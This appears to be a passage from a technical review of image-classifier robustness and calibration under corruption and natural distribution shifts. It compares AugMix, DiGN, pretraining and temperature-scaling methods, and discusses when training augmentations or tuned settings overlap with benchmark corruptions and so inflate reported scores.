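The weakly supervised model learned from social media photographs labeled with hashtags, so it is the clearest case of web-scale pretraining here. It lost about one point on C-bar, compared with 3 to 7 points for AugMix, DeepAugment and Patch Gaussian. If its pretraining had prepared it only for ImageNet-C's corruptions, it should have lost more.

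However, the comparison can detect only a difference in the model's familiarity with the two benchmarks. If social media photographs had prepared the model equally well for both, the model would still show no loss on C-bar. This is plausible because C-bar, though dissimilar from ImageNet-C, was not selected to be dissimilar from web images. Its corruptions come from online image filters and noise patterns, and people use similar filters on pictures they post.

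Comparing the two EfficientNets gives a rough idea of how much of a gain from extra data carries over from ImageNet-C to C-bar. Noisy Student also trains on many unlabeled images. It lowered the error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 points on C-bar, so a third of the gain carried over. But Noisy Student also distorts its training images more heavily, so the extra images may not explain the difference between the two models.

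### Calibration in "Beyond Overconfidence"

Familiarity could improve calibration too, since a network that has seen many foggy pictures may have learned how often it misclassifies them. Hekler and colleagues compared three recent architectures (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (Swin, ViT and ResNet). On clean ImageNet images, the recent networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT.

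On ImageNet-C, corruption offsets the recent networks' initial underconfidence, so their ECE falls as severity increases, while the older networks' ECE rises. The same happened on ImageNetV2, where ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it helped less as the shift grew. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, it made ConvNeXt's calibration worse. It also worsened EVA's calibration under severe corruption and even on ImageNetV2. ResNet and ViT still benefited on both ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2. After recalibration, the recent networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones, so offsetting errors don't explain their whole advantage.

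Hekler and colleagues attribute the pattern to the networks' training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data. Their main evidence is that the pattern disappeared when they fine-tuned the networks to classify skin lesions. ECE then rose with corruption for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Familiarity could explain this, because ImageNet-like photographs do little to prepare a network for corrupted images of skin.

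It isn't strong evidence about web-scale data, though. The recent networks were pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, not on a collection like LAION. The ViT was pretrained on nearly the same images and still showed the older pattern. Hekler and colleagues also name architecture, augmentation and regularization as possible causes, and they did not separate the effects of these from the effect of pretraining.

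### The same architecture with and without pretraining

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto et al., 2022) provides a better comparison. It reports results for networks of the same architecture with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, another name for essentially the same large collection. The table gives ECE, and the gain is the accuracy difference due to pretraining, in percentage points.

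| Test set | ConvNeXt-B, without | ConvNeXt-B, with | Accuracy gain | Swin-B, without | Swin-B, with | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 5.1% | 8.5% | 1.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.7 | 5.3% | 5.1% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 8.2% | 2.6% | 10.7 | 8.7% | 2.1% | 12.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 22.6% | 8.3% | 16.8 | 20.4% | 8.6% | 15.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.8% | 8.9% | 10.4 | 22.8% | 7.5% | 12.8 |

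Pretraining lowered ECE on every shifted set. Higher accuracy could explain the whole improvement on ImageNet-A, but on sketches ECE fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points more than accuracy rose, so the networks probably became less confident as well. Familiarity with this kind of image also mattered a lot in CLIP, and the larger collection may contain drawings too.

Pretraining also gave Swin-B the pattern that Hekler and colleagues found in recent networks, with a high ECE on clean images and a lower one on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. But architecture alone doesn't determine the pattern. For a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.9% on clean images, while Hekler and colleagues measured 9.4%. The two groups may have used different trained versions or prepared the images differently. In Pinto and colleagues' tests, changing only the image preparation roughly halved the clean-image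 ECE of most BiT networks.

### Foundation models under natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining under natural shifts, including several that a web collection is less likely to cover. They fine-tuned classifiers from foundation models (large models pretrained for general use), including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. Across eight tasks, these classifiers were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of recalibration method. ECE improved, though less clearly than the Brier score, which also partly reflects the fine-tuned models' higher accuracy.

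Foundation models are often larger than networks trained from scratch, so Roschewitz and colleagues checked whether size explained their better calibration. They found that a ViT-B initialized with DINOv2's weights was better calibrated than a ViT-B trained from scratch. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Size therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although the ViT-B comparison covers only one of the foundation models and doesn't control for accuracy.

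Familiarity can't easily explain the results on some of these shifts. Mammograms from a different scanner are probably rare in general web collections, and a model is unlikely to have learned from the web how one scanner's images differ from another's. Pretraining may instead give networks features that change less when the images do. The evidence against the overlap objection is weaker for the tasks with ordinary photographs or drawings, because these are common on the web. One of the models used in the medical tasks, BiomedCLIP, was pretrained on biomedical images, so some of its pretraining data may have been closer to the test images.

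The amount of data may not be the only cause either. *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (2025), unrelated to the similarly titled satellite study, ranked models by accuracy on shifted images. Fourteen of the top 15 were trained on images with text. The best of these reached 0.87, while the best model trained on a similarly large collection without text or labels reached 0.79. The paper suggests that language contributes to robustness, but captioned collections may also contain different images.

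### Augmentation on top of pretraining

One could directly test whether augmentation still improves calibration by fine-tuning the same web-pretrained model with and without AugMix or mixup, then comparing ECE on ImageNet-C and LAION-C. None of the 2025 studies by Li, Hekler, Roschewitz and their colleagues did this.

The closest recent evidence measures CLIP's accuracy. Several methods adapt CLIP to each test image by making altered copies of the image and adjusting the model's text input to make its predictions on the copies more certain. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* compares AugMix with random crops and flips for making these copies. AugMix gave little or no improvement on most distribution shifts and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A and on photographs of food. But these methods make the copies at test time, so the model doesn't learn from them as it would in AugMix training.

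The calibration results suggest that mixup's benefit depends on how confident the pretrained model already is. When Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned foundation models, label smoothing with entropy regularization still helped on most tasks, and mixup's softened labels could help in the same way. But lowering the confidence of an already underconfident network, such as the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested, would probably worsen calibration on clean images and possibly on mildly corrupted ones too.

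## When does an augmentation encode a known invariance, and when does it teach to the test?

An augmentation encodes a known invariance if its designer has good reason to think it leaves the correct label unchanged. It teaches to the test if it makes a network familiar with corruptions that are supposed to be new to the network at test time. The same augmentation can do both. Training on motion blur makes sense for a camera that produces motion blur, but a low error on ImageNet-C's motion blur is then weak evidence that the network can handle corruptions nobody foresaw.

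### The two arguments

A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A classifier $f$ is invariant to a transform $t$ if

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

for every image $x$. Designers already use this kind of knowledge when they train on mirrored and cropped pictures. If they also know that blur doesn't change a label, leaving blur out of training only gives users a worse network. Mintun and colleagues accept this for known corruptions. An engineer who knows what the network will face can simply apply those corruptions to the training images, and should match their real distribution as closely as possible.

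Once designers train a network on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, or on similar ones, its score on the benchmark no longer shows how well it would handle unknown corruptions. The network may well have improved, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

Suppose a factory has a camera above a fast conveyor belt, and the engineers know that its pictures have motion blur. They train on simulated motion blur and test on labeled pictures from the same camera. This is good engineering, and the test is fair because it measures what the factory needs. They can also fit a temperature on some of those pictures to bring the network's confidence closer to its accuracy on blurred images.

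Suppose they publish the network's ImageNet-C score. If training cut the error on motion blur from 60% to 30% and changed nothing else, the average error over the 15 corruptions would fall by 2 points. If it also cut the error on the other three blurs by 15 points each, the average would fall by 5 points. A reader who took this as a sign of general robustness would expect an improvement on fog or dust too, although the network handles both exactly as before. Likewise, the fitted temperature may be wrong when the lens fogs up.

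### Transforms that change the label

Some seemingly harmless alterations change an image's correct label. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose colours have been swapped for those of another picture, which can turn it into a different species. If the training program then keeps the old label, the network learns something false.

Whether recolouring is an invariance depends on the classes. It is harmless for telling birds from trucks but harmful for telling one finch species from another. A designer therefore can't rely on a list of standard operations without knowing the task.

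Whether an augmentation encodes a known invariance also depends on its strength. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 10 degrees leaves it a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. Very heavy blur leaves the label correct, but the picture no longer contains enough information to identify it.

An augmentation can preserve an image's label without preserving how confident a well-calibrated network should be. If blur makes one cat in three look like a dog, the network should be less sure about blurred cats than about sharp ones. The designer knows only that the *label* is invariant. A loss that rewards identical probabilities for the sharp and blurred pictures also treats confidence as invariant, and could make the network overconfident on the blurred one.

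### Invariances from architecture and from data

A designer can also build an invariance into the network itself. A convolutional network's predictions can change when an image moves by a single pixel, even though applying the same filters at every position should make the network insensitive to small shifts. MaxBlur pooling reduces this problem by smoothing the network's feature maps before reducing their resolution.

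In the AugMix experiments, a 50-layer network with MaxBlur pooling had an mCE of 73.4% on ImageNet-C, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary network. It did better on all 15 corruptions, with the largest gains on fog and contrast, neither of which resembles a shift of the image. The change was in the architecture, so altered training images can't explain the gains. However, Hendrycks and colleagues used a pretrained MaxBlur network and trained the ordinary one themselves, so different training settings may account for some of the improvement.

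They also tested both approaches on ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short videos in which an image gradually changes, for example by shifting, rotating or brightening. It measures how often the predicted class changes between consecutive frames, as a percentage of AlexNet's rate. For shifting images, the figure was 43% with ordinary training, 34% with MaxBlur pooling and 25% with AugMix.

AugMix trains on shifts and rotations, which directly overlap with two of the ten test perturbations in this benchmark. Its rates on those two fell by an average of 41%, compared with 33% on the other eight. The improvement was somewhat larger with direct overlap, but most of it extended to perturbations that AugMix doesn't apply. Few people would object to the overlap, because a small shift is an obvious invariance. The AugMix team applied its rule against overlap only to ImageNet-C.

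A third possibility is to learn the invariance from data. Augerino, a method from 2020, starts with a family of transforms, such as rotations and shifts, and learns during training how widely to vary each one. The training loss favours a wide range unless that range makes the labels harder to predict. With handwritten digits, for example, the range of rotations should stop growing before a 6 turns into a 9.

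An invariance learned this way can't be fitted to a corruption benchmark, as long as the training set contains only clean pictures. But the designer still chooses the family of transforms, and could include blur because ImageNet-C does. Clean pictures also provide little evidence about how much blur or noise a network will have to tolerate in use.

### Consistency training with Gaussian noise

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, trained networks to give similar predictions for clean and noisy copies of a picture. For each copy, their method, DiGN, draws a noise strength $\sigma$ between 0 and $\sigma_{\max}$ and adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ of that strength. The loss is

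$$-\ln p_y(x) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\delta}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

This has a good claim to encode an invariance. The average of $\sigma^2$ is $\sigma_{\max}^2/3$, and for weak noise the second term is approximately

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\sum_k p_k(x)\,\bigl\|\nabla_x \ln p_k(x)\bigr\|^2$$

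The sum measures how quickly the predictions change when the pixels change slightly, in any direction. Training with weak noise therefore teaches the network to ignore small pixel changes in general, not just one kind of grain. But fog and strong blur are not small changes, so the formula gives no reason to expect much improvement there.

Gaussian noise is also one of the benchmark's corruptions, and Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis left it out of their scores "for fairness". They kept shot, impulse and speckle noise, which they describe as unforeseen. An 18-layer network trained with DiGN correctly classified 91.1% of CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, 91.7% with shot noise, 91.7% with speckle noise and 89.4% with impulse noise. Including Gaussian noise would have changed the average by less than 0.1 points, so leaving out the exact duplicate removed almost none of the advantage from the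 overlap.

*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* also gives averages over 18 corruptions, again excluding Gaussian noise. The table shows results for a 121-layer network on CIFAR-10-C. The accuracy on the 15 corruptions that aren't noise can be calculated from the published averages.

| Training | Accuracy, three noises | Accuracy, other 15 | RMS calibration error, three noises | RMS calibration error, all 18 |
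|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5% | 78.3% | 32.6% | 20.7% |
| AugMix | 82.4% | 89.0% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| DiGN | 90.0% | 84.1% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| DiGN with AugMix | 90.9% | 89.8% | 2.5% | 2.6% |

DiGN raised accuracy by about 30 points on noise and by 6 on the other corruptions. On noise alone, it was more accurate than AugMix and equally well calibrated. Over all 18 corruptions, its calibration error was four times AugMix's. The noise results are excellent, and they are the relevant ones for an engineer with a noisy sensor. They are misleading as evidence about unknown corruptions, although the 6-point gain shows that the network learned more than how to handle noise.

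The results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the consistency term may keep confidence too high. The accuracy of an 18-layer network trained with it fell from 72.8% on clean images to 68.4% on the three noises, and ECE rose from 5.4% to 7.8%. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by only 2.0 points while its accuracy fell by 4.4. The network was still much better calibrated on noise than the ordinary one, whose ECE was 31.5%. Training on noisy copies with the ordinary loss gave an ECE of 10.8%, so any harm the consistency term does must be smaller than its benefits.

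### Settings chosen by benchmark score

Designers can fit a method to a benchmark without training on any of the test corruptions. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis report that they chose their settings to get a high accuracy on the noise corruptions that also appear in their main results. They therefore used shot, impulse and speckle noise both to help set the strength of the training noise and to test the method.

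The AugMix paper has milder examples. Hendrycks and colleagues compared AugMix's settings on ImageNet-C itself, though the results differed too little for the choice to matter much. For a competing method, training on Stylized-ImageNet, they adopted a setting that lowered its mCE by 0.6 points.

The problem could be serious with a larger search. A program could try all 512 combinations of AugMix's operations and keep the one with the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C. It would probably keep solarizing and shifting, because they help with impulse noise and motion blur. Every operation would be on the permitted list, and nobody would have added noise or blur, but the search would have selected the operations for their resemblance to the test. AutoAugment avoids this particular problem because it searches for accuracy on clean images.

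### Recalibration on corrupted images

The same question comes up with post-hoc recalibration, which adjusts a network's confidence without retraining it. A temperature fitted on clean images is usually too low for corrupted ones, so an obvious remedy is to fit it on deliberately corrupted images. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) alters the validation images in random directions and by random amounts, then fits existing recalibration methods to them. The tests used geometric transformations of CIFAR-10 images and a set of ImageNet perturbations. For every architecture, the altered validation set gave a lower average ECE than the unaltered one.

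Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, used a single corruption, pixelation. They made six versions of the validation set, one clean and five increasingly pixelated, and fitted a temperature to each. To calibrate a new set of unlabeled images, their adaptive method takes these steps:

1. Compute the network's average confidence on the new images.
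2. Find the validation set with the closest average confidence.
3. Use the temperature fitted on that set.

A random sample of 100 new images worked about as well as the full set. A simpler version that fits one temperature to all six sets together helped under severe corruption but, unlike the adaptive method, made calibration worse under mild corruption.

To avoid overlap with training, the researchers left brightness, contrast and saturation out of the test, because the networks had trained on pictures with all three randomly changed. They also left out pixelation, then repeated the experiment leaving out a different corruption in its place each time, and found that the choice made little difference.

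Pixelation still resembles blur and JPEG compression, which remained in the test, because all three destroy fine detail. The five strengths of pixelation were also the benchmark's five severities, so the simpler version fits its temperature to a range of difficulty much like the one in the test. A real camera might produce mostly mild blur, and that temperature would then be too high.

Recalibration leaves much less room for teaching to the test than training does. A temperature is one number, so it can't store what pixelation looks like. Rescaling by it also leaves every predicted class unchanged, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement in calibration.

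The adaptive method does need a stable relation between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 70% on both pixelated and foggy pictures but is right on 55% of the pixelated ones and 62% of the foggy ones. A temperature that corrects the pixelated set lowers average confidence by 15 points. If it does the same on the foggy pictures, the network's confidence there falls to 55%, which is 7 points too low.

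Natural shifts provide a test of this assumption that the corruptions can't. The figures are ECEs for a 50-layer ImageNet network.

| Recalibration | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Temperature fitted on clean images | 4.8% | 16.1% |
| One temperature for all six sets | 4.7% | 15.9% |
| Temperature chosen by average confidence | 4.4% | 10.7% |

The adaptive method cut the ECE on sketches by a third compared with ordinary temperature scaling, even though a pencil sketch doesn't look like a pixelated photograph. The remaining error of 10.7% is still large, so the relation between confidence and accuracy was only partly the same. The method also failed on Office-Home, a set of 65 kinds of object shown in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The networks tested on it had already been adapted to the new type of image, and their average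 ECE was 14.3% with the adaptive method and 14.0% with no recalibration.

### Separate corruptions for training, validation and testing

Mintun and colleagues propose treating the transforms themselves as data, with training augmentations as the training set and benchmark corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so few examples, standard practice in machine learning would call for separate sets for training, choosing settings and a single final test.

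The validation and test corruptions can be applied to the same ImageNet pictures, because only the corruptions have to be new in the final test. The two groups of corruptions also have to be dissimilar. Mintun and colleagues argue that designers should treat an augmentation that resembles a test corruption with the same care as an identical one.

ImageNet-C's own four validation corruptions don't meet this condition. Gaussian blur resembles the test's defocus blur, and speckle noise resembles its shot noise. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis compared nine training methods on CIFAR-10. For eight of them, accuracy on speckle noise and shot noise differed by at most 1.3 points, and for ordinary training the difference was 3.3 points. A designer who picks the setting with the best result on speckle noise is therefore also picking one of the best for shot noise.

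A team could choose its settings on ImageNet-C and run the final test on ImageNet-C-bar. This would work only until designers start comparing settings on C-bar. It would then be a validation set too, and someone would have to build a new test. The team should also report final results for each corruption separately, because one or two of C-bar's ten corruptions can dominate the average.

A team can still train the network it deploys on all the available corruptions. It could first measure how well its method generalizes with some corruptions held out, then train the final network on everything it expects to encounter. The published score would measure the method, so the final network would need its own test on real images from the place where it will be used.

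### Reporting in recent calibration papers

Recent calibration papers still tend to report averages over the standard corruptions. In *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) rebuild a trained transformer so that each layer also passes on its uncertainty. Their main results for CIFAR-10-C are averages over all 15 corruptions and five severities. For a small vision transformer, ECE fell from 24.3% to 22.3% and accuracy from 69.7% to 68.9%. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain the lower ECE, but the average doesn't show whether calibration improved on most corruptions or only on a few.

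*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a copy of the network from early in training, when it is better calibrated, and penalizes the final network if its predictions move too far from the copy's. The paper plots ECE on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at each severity, which is more informative than a single average, but it doesn't split the corruptions into development and test groups either.

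These two methods don't work by adding distorted pictures to the training set, and Xie and colleagues choose their early copy using ordinary validation images, so the lack of a split matters less here than for AugMix or DiGN. The risk is greater for the mixup variants and other augmentation methods recently evaluated on the same benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues went further by adding natural shifts to the CIFAR corruptions, and Roschewitz and colleagues used natural shifts throughout.

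Evaluating a network on CIFAR-10-C already produces separate predictions for each corruption, so papers could report the accuracy, ECE and Brier score for each one without any new experiments. Readers could then leave out the corruptions that resemble a method's augmentations and see how much of the gain remains.
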